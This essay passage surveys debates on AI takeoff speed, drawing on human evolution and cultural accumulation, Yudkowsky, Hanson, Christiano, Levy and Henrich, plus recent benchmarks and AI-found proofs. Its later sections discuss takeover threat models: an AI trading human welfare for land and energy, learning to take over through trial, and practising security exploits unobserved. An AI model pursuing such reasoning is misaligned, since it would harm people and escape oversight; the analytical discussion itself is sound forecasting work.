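In a population of 500,000, a mutation that gives a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading to everyone, and takes 875 generations to do so. At 25 years each, about 240,000 generations have passed since the human and chimpanzee lines separated. If such mutations could spread only one at a time, about 275 could have done so. Many independent mutations can spread at once, so the total could be much higher. But a complicated new organ needs parts that build on earlier parts, and there was little time for one to evolve.

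Yudkowsky attributes most of the gap in intelligence between early hominins and modern humans to better ways of processing information rather than to brain size. He argues that the size of an organ can change quickly, so if an early hominin's brain had only needed to become four times larger, evolution would have produced human intelligence much sooner. An AI developer who wanted to repeat that step would therefore probably need a better design as well as more computers.

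### Did each step get harder?

Yudkowsky also uses the analogy to ask whether intelligence becomes harder to improve as it increases, and he looks for the answer in the history of the brain.

The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with less. If extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection should shrink the brain and use the energy elsewhere. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, so the benefits of extra thinking must have kept outweighing the energy it used. Yudkowsky also sees no sign in the fossils that each improvement took much longer than the last.

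This matters because AI systems could work on improving AI. AI research might therefore speed up as AI systems become more capable, whereas natural selection did not speed up as our ancestors became cleverer. Suppose the first doubling of AI systems' ability takes 12 months, each doubling makes research twice as fast, and each doubling requires *h* times as much work as the one before.

| *h* | Months for successive doublings | What happens |
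|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 … | Explosive growth within 24 months |
| 1.5 | 12, 9, 6.75, 5.1 … | Explosive growth within 48 months |
| 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 … | Steady doubling |
| 3 | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 … | Progress slows down |

No real process could follow the first two rows all the way, since it would hit physical limits. But a small difference in *h* can determine whether progress accelerates or fades. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear reactor, where neutrons set off more neutrons. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, 1,000 neutrons die out within 10,000 rounds, but if each produces 1.001, there are about 22 million after 10,000 rounds.

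But the fossil record is poor evidence about *h*. If the cultural brain hypothesis is right, brains could have kept growing because there was more and more to learn from other people, even if each improvement in reasoning was harder to achieve than the last. Yudkowsky acknowledges a similar problem with sexual selection, which could give a slightly cleverer animal far more offspring than its better problem-solving alone would. He thinks the effect was too small to overturn his conclusion, but nobody has measured it.

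Human brains probably stopped growing long before farming and industry began, so whatever changed in them took a long time by human standards to have its full effect.

### Hanson's reply

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, written after a live debate in 2011, Hanson argues that humans' main advantage was the ability to accumulate insights through culture. Culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough supporting features, such as language, free hands and a wide range of places to live. Culture then grows rapidly. A species could cross this threshold without much improvement in how each brain thinks.

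Hanson also points out that chimpanzees could neither copy humans nor work alongside them. Peoples who came late to farming or industry could copy and work with those who started earlier, so they still gained a lot. He thinks humans came to dominate chimpanzees so completely partly because chimpanzees could borrow so little. AI companies can hire one another's staff, read one another's papers and buy the same chips, so a company that made a breakthrough should find it harder to leave the others behind.

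Yudkowsky accepts that the Moon landing overstates the difference between one human brain and one chimpanzee brain, since there are far more humans and they can talk to one another. The more of human success we attribute to population size or writing, the less we can attribute to better brains. If most of that success came from starting to accumulate knowledge, it came from a step that a species can take only once.

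He answers that humans may be only just over the threshold. People pass on a small part of what they know, slowly, through speech and writing, whereas an AI system could copy a complete skill to thousands of others. Someone who thinks the gain was one-time can reply that the first step matters most. A population that keeps even 1% of its discoveries eventually builds up a large store of knowledge, which a population that keeps none can never do. Keeping 99% would only make the store grow faster.

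But a store of knowledge that grew 99 times as fast would add a century's worth in about a year. So the cultural explanation is a better reason to doubt a sudden jump than to doubt rapid progress.

Yudkowsky also asks why printing and industry brought such large gains if humans had already crossed the important threshold. Printing is a weak example, since its effect on productivity is unclear. Industry is a better one, because industrial growth began long after people could speak and write.

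### Christiano: evolution was not trying to build engineers

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered an influential explanation of the human jump. He argued that natural selection favoured chimpanzees that survived and reproduced as chimpanzees. Because it did not favour skill at science or building up a culture, simple changes that would have greatly improved those skills could go unused for millions of years.

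Selection also doesn't favor traits for their future benefits. A chimpanzee that was slightly better at teaching might have helped its group's distant descendants but would have gained little itself. When conditions changed and these skills began to benefit the individuals who had them, evolution could improve them quickly, so the change looked sudden.

AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start and keep testing for usefulness. Christiano expects them to find simple improvements early, when these still make only a modest difference. If Christiano is right, monkeys bred over thousands of generations for their ability to teach and invent should progress fairly steadily towards technology, rather than suddenly after a long wait.

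Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this question in a long online exchange. Yudkowsky argued that evolution selected people for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, yet the same brains could later do nuclear physics. Since there was little time for a separate change for each new skill, he inferred that a few changes to the design of a mind can open up a very wide range of subjects at once.

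He also doubts that a technology with most of the ideas behind a later one must achieve a large part of the later one's effect. No cryptocurrency released a year before Bitcoin had nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Chimpanzees share most of our brain design but have made no progress toward reaching the Moon.

Christiano replied that large jumps mostly happen where few people have been trying. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, broke the trend because a large, well-funded team had entered a field that individual programmers had led. He expected far more money to go into AI before it became powerful enough to transform the world. By then, he argued, other people would already have made the easy gains.

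Yudkowsky is right that Christiano's explanation does not rule out a design that suddenly makes many subjects learnable. But the breadth of human skills is weaker evidence for such a design than he suggests. For nearly all of the last 300,000 years, people with brains like ours knew no nuclear physics, and a physicist today learns most of it from others. Some of the breadth therefore comes from accumulated knowledge rather than from individual brains. Brains matter too, since chimpanzees that humans raise and teach still do not learn physics.

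### Ngo's doubts

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo divided Christiano's explanation into two claims. He gave a 50% probability to the first, that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. He gave 30% to the second, that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple but powerful improvement. If the claims were independent, the chance that both are true would be 15%.

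That does not make a sudden jump 85% likely, because the original argument could still be wrong even if the reply to it fails. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He called the arguments on both sides speculative and stressed that they leave out most of what matters.

His doubts about the animals concern why other species have so little culture. Evolution may have overlooked an easy gain, as Christiano thinks. But culture may simply be of little use to an animal with a poorer memory or weaker social skills. Ngo cites work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on how accurately animals copy. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill lasts on average for

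1/(1 − *p*) attempts at copying it.

That is 10 attempts at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Slightly better memory could therefore make culture much more valuable, even if evolution had overlooked nothing. AI developers might then see a similarly sharp rise, however carefully they selected for usefulness. The rise would probably be less sharp for a whole culture than for a single skill, because only easy skills survive careless copying.

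Ngo gave a probability of only 15% to a third possibility, that language and teaching are too complicated to evolve without strong general abilities. In that case an AI system might also acquire important skills quickly once it had the abilities they depend on.

Ngo is even less confident that AI developers will notice every simple improvement. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book on an early kind of neural network in 1969, most of the field neglected neural networks for years, though they later became the basis of modern AI. Such a delay can make the eventual jump larger, because an idea that would have brought a small gain on an old computer may bring a large one on a much more powerful machine.

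Developers may also select for the wrong thing. They train a system by having a computer adjust millions or billions of numbers until the system scores well, but the behavior they can easily score may differ from the behavior they want. They could then resemble evolution, which selected for one thing and produced something else as a by-product.

### Barnett and the abrupt arrival of culture

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, drew on Henrich's work in 2019 to argue that if humans dominate because of raw innovative ability, a small change in brain design may have caused a huge jump, and AI might jump in the same way. If humans dominate because they can absorb an accumulated culture, he saw less reason to expect a sudden jump in AI. AI systems could already learn from human writing, though not very well, and he saw no obvious barrier between learning from it badly and learning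 from it efficiently.

He later described the start of cultural accumulation as a step from zero to one. The first species to take it had no competitors. An AI system that absorbed culture slightly faster than people would enter a world where human civilisation already existed, and Barnett expected it to become one more contributor to the economy, like a brilliant professor.

His critics pointed out that the ability to learn from culture went from almost useless to decisive in a very short time by evolutionary standards. If a small change caused that, the cultural explanation still includes a sudden jump, but in learning rather than reasoning. Another objection was that early language models picked up knowledge superficially. A new design might let a system understand more deeply the more it read, which would suddenly make human libraries far more useful to it.

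This is a serious objection, but it mainly concerns catching up with what humans already know. Early humans had to create the culture they learned from, which took many thousands of years. An AI system can start with a large part of what people have written, so it could reach the limits of recorded human knowledge very quickly. Going beyond those limits is a different task, because it requires new discoveries.

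### Pope and Kulveit on what culture changed

In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope gave a more mechanical account of the jump. An animal learns throughout its life, but most of what it learns is lost when it dies. Only its genes remain, and natural selection changes those very slowly. Culture let people pass on some of what they learned.

Pope illustrated the difference with a rough calculation. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation. If only one ten-thousandth of that learning survives through culture, the next generation inherits the equivalent of more than 100,000 adjustments, while genetic evolution has taken one step. A change in a brain cell is hardly comparable to a generation of natural selection, but the calculation explains why progress could speed up so much without much change in the brain.

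AI developers do not waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into training a few large models and keep the results. Pope concluded that AI training already has the gain humans got from culture, and that the human jump therefore gives no reason to expect a similar jump in AI. Ngo had touched on this point in a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, saying that a sharp cultural shift had caused part of the human jump and would be absent from AI training.

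Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI safety, thought Pope had the biology wrong. Animals already pass on information in many ways besides genes, including imitation and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. If passing on learning were so valuable, he argued, they should have been doing much more of it. The peanut-box experiment with chimpanzees and the simulation of orangutan diets partly support him.

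A weaker version of Pope's account could still be right. Animals pass on learning, but they rarely seem to build on it, and without improvement from one generation to the next, their shared knowledge stays small. Kulveit offers other possible explanations for humans' rise. Culture may have become a second evolutionary process once ideas spread faster than people forgot them. Fire, language and trade may each have mattered as much as how much children could learn from their parents.

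He concluded that nobody understands the transition well enough to say what it implies for AI. If it depended on finding one particular combination of ideas by chance, AI might also jump ahead unexpectedly. He also argued that AI still had comparable waste to remove. In 2023, for example, a chatbot had usually forgotten anything new a person explained to it by the next conversation.

Kulveit's objection applies to everyone who draws a firm conclusion from the analogy, including Yudkowsky. If nobody knows what caused the human jump, nobody can say whether AI developers are about to repeat it or have already had its benefits. The human case shows only that, at least once, gradual changes in brains led to a very large change in what their owners could do.

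### Sudden, fast or far?

Separating how abrupt a change is from how long it takes and how far it goes clarifies much of the disagreement. A system whose ability doubles every month never makes a sudden jump, but after a year it is 4,096 times as capable. Another system might improve by half overnight and then stop improving.

AI progress could be continuous and still be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but steep. The essay describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expects AI to improve without a sudden break but still go from being able to do 20% of human work to all of it in about three years.

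Supporters of a gradual takeoff can therefore expect something very fast by ordinary standards:

| | Expected kind of change | Expected timescale |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | One system suddenly pulls far ahead | Weeks or hours |
| Christiano | AI becomes steadily more useful, then speeds up its own development | About a year for its impact to double, then less |
| Davidson | Continuous but steep improvement | Three years from 20% to 100% of human work, about one more to well beyond human ability |
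| Hanson | The whole economy starts to grow faster | A few years at most, after which output doubles every week to month |

Yudkowsky's timescale comes from a definition quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. "FOOM" is his word for a rapid, local increase in an AI's ability. Hanson's timescale comes from comparing earlier changes in growth, such as those that farming and industry brought.

The chimpanzee analogy is mainly relevant to how suddenly AI would pull ahead, and even there the answer depends on how evolutionary time is converted into research time. Modern humans have existed for about 5% of the time since our line separated from the chimpanzees'. If those 6 million years correspond to ten years of AI research, the whole history of *Homo sapiens* takes six months and everything since the start of farming takes less than a week. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about this kind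 of conversion. Yudkowsky thought an AI that was mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or an hour, before one that was great at it. Christiano thought AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, much as culture overtook genetic evolution.

There is no formula for choosing the right timescale for comparing the rise of humans with AI progress. Cultural change took thousands of years because people need years to learn and have to persuade one another, and it would not have gone faster just because humans had evolved more quickly. An AI system's pace would depend on how fast it learns and how long its experiments take.

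How far AI could go is a separate question. Yudkowsky notes that nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so physics should allow minds that think a million times faster than ours. Such a mind could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He also cites experiments in which people make elementary reasoning mistakes. These are reasons to expect room for improvement above the human level, and they would be equally good if our ancestors had developed at a steady rate. A jump between apes and humans does not show that there is another one above us. Humans might have crossed the last important threshold, although Yudkowsky doubts that such a young species has crossed them all.

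### The record so far

AI has improved very quickly on some tests. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects and counted how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026.

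Progress was faster still on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2's score on the standard setup as 79%.

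Such figures can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a freelance project has ten steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A system that gets each step right 69% of the time completes about 2.5% of projects, and one that gets each step right 91.5% of the time completes about 41%. Raising the reliability of each step by about a third therefore increases the number of finished projects more than sixteenfold. Test designers also choose problems that current systems cannot solve, so scores on new tests tend to start near zero.

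The change in usefulness is still real, because clients pay for finished projects. Yudkowsky therefore has a fair point that a moderate improvement in the parts can produce a very large improvement in the whole, and people who watch only the whole may get little warning.

Christiano can cite developments since 2021 as evidence for his view. That year he predicted that poor coding assistants would be followed by slightly better ones, and that programming would become much faster well before any AI takeover. He considered Codex, an early coding model, almost useless at the time. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. More than a billion people use AI, so weaker systems found uses before stronger ones arrived.

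Christiano also expected companies to invest perhaps trillions of dollars, largely in the hope of future profits. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, because he thought regulation and bureaucracy would keep AI from earning enough to attract such sums. According to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026 alone. Not all of it is for AI, but Christiano's forecast was much closer than Yudkowsky's.

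He was less accurate about how quickly competitors catch up. In the same exchange he expected Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, to lose its large markup, but its profit margins rose over the next four years. Evidence from AI models is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic had fairly similar scores on ARC-AGI-3 in November, and the best freely downloadable models are only months behind. But on the freelance projects, Claude Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which both scored about 21%. Such a lead could matter a lot if it lasted, though so far rivals have tended to catch up.

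Christiano's most specific forecast, still unresolved, was that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy has not come close to that rate. Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth right up to a sudden end, so ordinary growth now is not evidence for either view. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view yielded hardly any predictions that anyone could check beforehand. That is a reasonable complaint, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky is wrong.

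Yudkowsky was closer to right than Hanson about the source of AI progress. In 2011 Hanson gave most of the credit for successes in AI to cheaper hardware and the combination of many small contributions, and little to new designs. Yudkowsky expected better methods to matter more than hardware. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) reports that recent gains have come mainly from better methods, although computing power may still be the most important resource for research. Hanson could reply that "better methods" covers many small improvements, which is how he expected innovation to happen.

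None of these scores measures *h*, the amount by which each improvement makes the next one harder. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) comes closer. It estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year. If better AI were already speeding up the research that improves AI, this yearly reduction should be growing, and by more than extra researchers and computers could explain.

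## Could one very intelligent agent do without a society?

Many accounts of a sudden takeoff describe a single AI system that outthinks everyone else. Levy, who uses the deaths of Burke and Wills to illustrate the limits of human ingenuity, thinks people fear such a system more than they should. His 2016 argument runs as follows:

1. Humans dominate the planet mainly because of cumulative culture. Intelligence was necessary for this but not sufficient.
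2. A machine that was merely more intelligent than people would therefore lack the main source of their power.
3. AI systems could develop a cumulative culture too, and might improve it faster than people improve theirs.
4. Groups solve problems better when their members hold different views.
5. AI systems would therefore have a reason to keep humans flourishing, as a source of different views.

Levy calls the rival explanation of human success the *Martian model*, after the film *The Martian*, in which a stranded astronaut survives by reasoning his way through one problem after another. Levy thinks people expect a more intelligent machine to be more powerful because they wrongly accept this model.

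### Intelligence without culture

Levy points out that human power has grown enormously over the past 50,000 years, while human intelligence probably hasn't. This is good evidence that intelligence alone is not sufficient for such power. But he goes too far when he writes that humans without culture are not much more impressive at solving problems than gorillas or baboons. Young children learn some abstract rules far faster than chimpanzees do, and vocabulary probably explains only part of that difference.

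Even if culture explains human success, an AI system might succeed in some other way. Levy accepts this, noting that humans can outcompete birds without learning to fly. One possibility he considers is that AI would lack the biases that make people depend on one another. Unlike scientists, a machine that weighed evidence evenly might not need rivals to find the flaws in its theories.

Levy replies that every reasoner needs shortcuts. Someone choosing a restaurant could consider the price, the distance, the weather, the day of the week and endless other factors, so even a very fast thinker needs a rule for when to stop. He also suspects that biased advocates together explore more possibilities than neutral judges would. These are good reasons to expect AI systems to have blind spots. But developers could get the benefits of rivalry by having one copy of a system defend a theory and another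 attack it.

The other possibility depends on how fast the world changes, because learning from others is most useful when conditions change at a moderate pace. If the world stopped changing, an AI system could read everything people had learned and then outperform them through greater intelligence. Levy considers this unlikely, since AI would probably speed up change. But very rapid change also threatens his argument, because it makes inherited knowledge outdated and favours whoever makes discoveries fastest on their own. He hopes the internet will let people share discoveries fast enough to keep up.

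### Would AI systems need people?

Levy sees no obstacle in principle to AI systems having a culture, so his optimism depends on his claim that they would value human diversity. He cites evidence that even ignorant dissenters can improve a group's decisions. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) offers some support for this. It describes debates between AI models of different sizes, in which the largest models supplied most of the useful criticism but a very small one sometimes worked out the right answer.

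An AI system could have a reason to keep people around and still have a stronger reason not to. Suppose that human ideas are worth 1 unit to it, and that it could gain 5 units by using people's land and energy for something else it wants. Its reason to preserve humanity would then be outweighed.

The reason might also apply to very few people. Plant breeders value the wild relatives of wheat as a source of useful genes, but they can keep the seeds in a freezer while farmers plough the land where the plants grew. Levy answers that AI systems would need people who are free to think and investigate, since a static collection produces no new ideas. That need might protect a community of researchers, but it would not obviously protect eight billion people or leave them in charge of their own future.

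An AI system could also get different views from other AI systems, though at present this works imperfectly. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that simulated groups agreed more than the human groups had, and *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) cites work linking dense communication between AI agents to premature agreement on scientific ideas. But developers may well find ways to make systems differ more, for example by training them on different material.

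Levy concedes most of this. He writes that AI systems might simulate diversity better than humans could supply it, that they might outpace people culturally, and that very high intelligence might not need culture at all. His more modest conclusion, that greater intelligence does not guarantee greater power, still holds. His hope that AI would keep humans flourishing is much weaker, because it depends on AI systems prioritizing new knowledge over any goal that conflicts with human welfare.

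### The argument from data

A different argument for the limits of a lone intelligence concerns evidence. According to the essay *Limits to Learning*, new knowledge comes from trial and error in the world, and no amount of thinking can replace it. The essay appeals to *scaling laws*, which describe how a language model's errors fall as the model grows and learns from more text. A common form is

error = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ,

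where *N* is the size of the model, *D* is the amount of training data, *E* is the error that no model could avoid, and the other letters are constants. Suppose that limited size and limited data each contribute 10 units of error, and that *a* is 0.3. A model 100 times larger cuts the first contribution to about 2.5, but the second stays at 10. Without more data, even an infinitely large model would keep making those errors.

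The essay gives readers a hypothetical choice between an IQ of 200 and immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years. It also applies the argument to an AI takeover. A system that had never taken over the world would have to learn how by trying, and it would probably fail conspicuously first. A system that rewrote its own code would face the same problem, and a mistake might disable it.

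Intelligence helps an investigator choose which data to collect, as well as learn more from the data already available. The author understated this benefit in replying to a commenter who objected that more intelligent people learn faster. He or she accepted that a larger model can extract more from the same data but thought the gains soon shrink. Suppose that one of 1,024 water samples is contaminated and a laboratory can test any mixture of them. Testing the samples one at a time takes about 512 tests on average. Testing half of them together, then half of those that could still be contaminated, and so on, takes only 10. No method can guarantee an answer in fewer than 10 tests, because each yes-or-no result can at best halve the number of possible samples.

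Intelligence can greatly reduce the need for evidence, but can't eliminate it. An AI system could practise finding security flaws on its own copy of a program, where others might not notice its failures. It could also learn from other people's attempts, as Pizarro could learn from Cortés. The argument that a lack of data limits intelligence is strongest where experiments are slow and nobody has tried anything similar. Asia Financial's *The Idea of AI Super-Intelligence is a 'Fantasy'* reports that the AI researcher Tim Dettmers applies this argument to robots, saying that data from the physical world costs too much to collect.

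### Henrich on AI

In a 2025 interview, *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Henrich that his theory predicts an enormous jump from AI. He reasoned that if innovation depends on how many minds are connected and how well they copy one another, AI systems should excel at it, because they could copy everything they know, exchange information without putting it into words, and run in almost unlimited numbers.

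Henrich agreed that AI had great potential to expand the collective brain, but said he had no strong opinions about how this would turn out. He worried mainly that a population of AI systems might be too uniform. Many human innovations began as copying mistakes or chance meetings. He described a Silicon Valley study that tracked people's phones and found that companies cited each other's patents more often when their employees went to the same coffee shops. Wars, pandemics and bad weather also force societies to try new things. And people have problems they care about solving, whereas he still saw AI as a tool.

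Patel replied that AI would make it easier to experiment with whole organisations. Nobody knows how to reproduce a company like SpaceX, he argued, because much of what makes it work is in its employees' heads. If all the employees were AI systems, someone could make a thousand copies of the company and set each to work on a different problem. Henrich warned that an exact copy might stop working once conditions changed, but accepted that keeping many different versions could solve this.

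He also agreed with Patel that his own work suggests a single, isolated superintelligence is less likely to be very powerful. He thinks people who fear such a system wrongly credit human achievements to individual brains. This leaves open what a large population of AI systems could do, and whether the distinction between one system and a population makes sense for software.

### Starting with the library

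Developers train language models on a large part of what people have written, so a model starts with much of human culture and is not isolated in the way that Franklin's crew was. In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that such models, like writing, print or markets, are best understood as a way for people to use information that others have accumulated, rather than as intelligent agents.

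This explains where the models' knowledge comes from, but it has become less adequate as a description of what they do, since a library does not carry out freelance projects or prove theorems. More important for Levy's argument, an AI system can depend on past human culture without depending on living humans. It would still lack whatever nobody has written down, including tacit skills like those scientists needed to build a laser, which they could not do from published articles alone. Levy notes that an AI system might need a body to acquire some of these skills.

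### One agent or a million?

After one person has spent ten years learning surgery, the next has to start from the beginning, but developers can train an AI model once and run as many copies as their computers allow. The copies do not automatically share what each learns later, so one copy has to record a discovery where the others can read it, or developers have to train the discovery into the next version. Both methods are much faster than raising a new generation of people.

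In Henrich's model of population size, α is the skill that a typical learner loses in copying. Computers can copy software exactly, so for software α is close to zero. If 1,000 copies each try something slightly different, with only a tenth of the variation found among human learners, skill rises by 0.1 × (0.577 + ln 1,000), or about 0.75, per generation. That is almost as much as for the 4,000 people learning a hard skill in the earlier example.

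If the copies do not vary at all, however, skill does not rise, even with a billion of them, so Henrich is right that a uniform population would stagnate. AI systems could avoid this without relying on copying mistakes, by keeping an exact copy of the best method so far and varying the other copies on purpose. They would still need a reliable way to tell which variation is best.

### Why AlphaGo Zero could do without human games

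DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero met that requirement in 2017, the year after Levy's paper appeared. It learned Go from the rules alone, whereas an earlier version had begun by studying human games. A neural network took in a board position and produced a list of promising moves and an estimate of who would win. The program used these to search ahead, running about 1,600 simulations before each move. The search usually found better moves than the network had suggested, so training adjusted the network to match them and to predict the winner more accurately. The improved network then made the next search better.

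AlphaGo Zero began by playing at random. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It had rediscovered some standard sequences that people had developed over centuries, and it eventually played others, new to human players, more often. Each version started from the improvements of the last, so this was a ratchet within a single program.

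*Limits to Learning* treats Go as a special case, because self-play supplied practically unlimited data. The rules of Go are complete, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly. Each game has an exact result, and games are quick to simulate. AlphaGo Zero played about 19 a second. If each had taken a day, like a quick laboratory experiment, playing them one after another would have taken more than 13,000 years. AlphaGo Zero shows that one system can surpass an accumulated human culture without learning from it, but only where feedback is quick and exact.

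### A proof in three days

Mathematics is much broader than Go, and its problems do not come with a list of legal moves that leads to a win or a loss. But it does have reliable feedback. A program called Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language, and AI systems used it for several of their results in the autumn of 2026.

One of these was the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. It concerns formulas that turn a string of 0s and 1s into a number between 0 and 1. Each formula is a polynomial of degree *d*, so it never multiplies more than *d* digits together. The *influence* of a digit is roughly how much the result changes, on average, when that digit flips. The conjecture states that if the result varies substantially between strings, at least one digit must have a noticeable influence, however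 long the string is. The average of a thousand random digits is consistent with this because, although each digit has little influence, the average hardly varies.

The conjecture matters because of an already known link to quantum computing. If a quantum algorithm reads its input *T* times, the probability that it answers "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T*. If influential digits always exist, an ordinary computer could read the most influential digit, then the next, until the probability hardly depended on the rest. Quantum computers therefore could not answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads than ordinary computers.

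The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the conjecture with copies of a non-public Anthropic model, as it announced in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). David Turturean of PSI built the research system and gave it the problem, and it had a complete proof on the third day. According to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026), AI models also wrote the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the Lean version, and Turturean reviewed the paper.

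The system relied on a great deal of earlier human work. People had posed the question, explained why it mattered and proved many special cases, one of them only that August. The proof builds on work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI*, the crucial new step was an inequality that the system derived by pairing strings of 0s and 1s in a special way. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) explains the proof for other researchers and connects each main step to earlier mathematics.

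Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, thought that people would very probably have proved the conjecture given some more years. He was surprised that it was not among the 372 results OpenAI had released a month earlier, since he assumed OpenAI had tried it. If it had, one company's system succeeded where another's had failed, which slightly favours having different systems.

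### A stranger proof

OpenAI's release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding an answer even slightly better than the one a standard method gives is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reactions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career.

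Moshkovitz found the paper almost impossible to read without help from AI. It cited a lot of earlier work, often without explaining why it applied. Its central element was a new *code*, a way of representing information so that a quick test can detect errors. The code was different from the two that specialists already knew for such proofs, the long code and the short code. She called it "alien craziness". By the end of October she was giving a talk about the proof.

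Both proofs are evidence against the idea that a system trained on human writing can only recombine what people have already thought of, unless "recombine" also covers most human mathematics. They do not show that AI can do without culture, because the problems, the concepts and many of the tools came from people. But no mathematician had to supply the missing ideas while the systems were working, and living people then had to learn from the AI. This is nearly the reverse of the relationship Levy hoped for.

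### When the answer needs an experiment

The correctness of a proof doesn't depend on the physical world, so a system can find and check one entirely on a computer. PSI's chief executive, Matt Pines, contrasts this with physics, where researchers have to test their calculations by experiment, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*.

Suppose a project takes four months of thinking and six months of waiting for experiments. If thinking became a million times faster, the project would still take six months. To go faster, researchers would have to run more experiments at once or choose them better. If better choices halved the number of experiments, the project would take three months, which is a large gain but far less than a millionfold one.

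Data from past experiments can sometimes replace new ones. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins that nobody has examined in a laboratory, often very accurately. It could learn to do so because biologists had spent decades measuring the shapes of more than 100,000 others. In fields without such a collection, people or machines have to gather the data. Robots controlled by AI could do this without human help, but the experiments would still take time because cells have to grow and materials have to wear out.

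### Was every intelligence explosion social?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, reject the idea of a single dominant mind. They argue that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new form of social organisation rather than better individual brains. Their examples are primate groups, language, and the combination of writing, law and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe, for instance, helped run an economy by keeping grain accounts without understanding the whole of it. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, which can already copy themselves, divide up a task and combine the results.

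The evolutionary evidence is mixed. Diet predicts primate brain size better than group size does. Even if social learning drove the growth of human brains, it still changed individual brains.

Their evidence from AI comes from a study that two of them co-wrote, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 8,262 problems to two models that write out their reasoning before answering and to ordinary versions of them, then had another AI model look for signs of conversation in the text. The reasoning models more often asked and answered their own questions, changed perspective and reconciled conflicting ideas, even after the researchers accounted for the length of the text. Kim and colleagues call this a "society of thought".

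They then tested whether the conversational style causes better answers. In a smaller model, they found a pattern of internal activity associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" and strengthened it while the model played a number game. For example, the model had to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and pushing the activity in the opposite direction lowered it to 23.8%.

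In another experiment, the researchers first trained small models on solutions written as either dialogue or monologue, then rewarded the models only for accuracy and correct formatting. After 40 rounds of reward training, the dialogue version of one model had reached about 38% accuracy and the monologue version 28%. A version trained on neither kind of solution eventually caught up with the dialogue version. It had also become more conversational, although it was not rewarded for this.

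These experiments are good evidence that questioning and changing course help a model reason, but weaker evidence that it contains anything like a society. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its results much more often, and one person working alone can say "wait, that's wrong". Strengthening other conversational patterns, chosen at random, helped far less. The training experiments used small models and simple tasks. More conversation also isn't always worth the extra computing. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), debate between ten copies of a small reasoning model raised accuracy on one test from 85% to 90%, but used almost 15 times as much text as a single copy.

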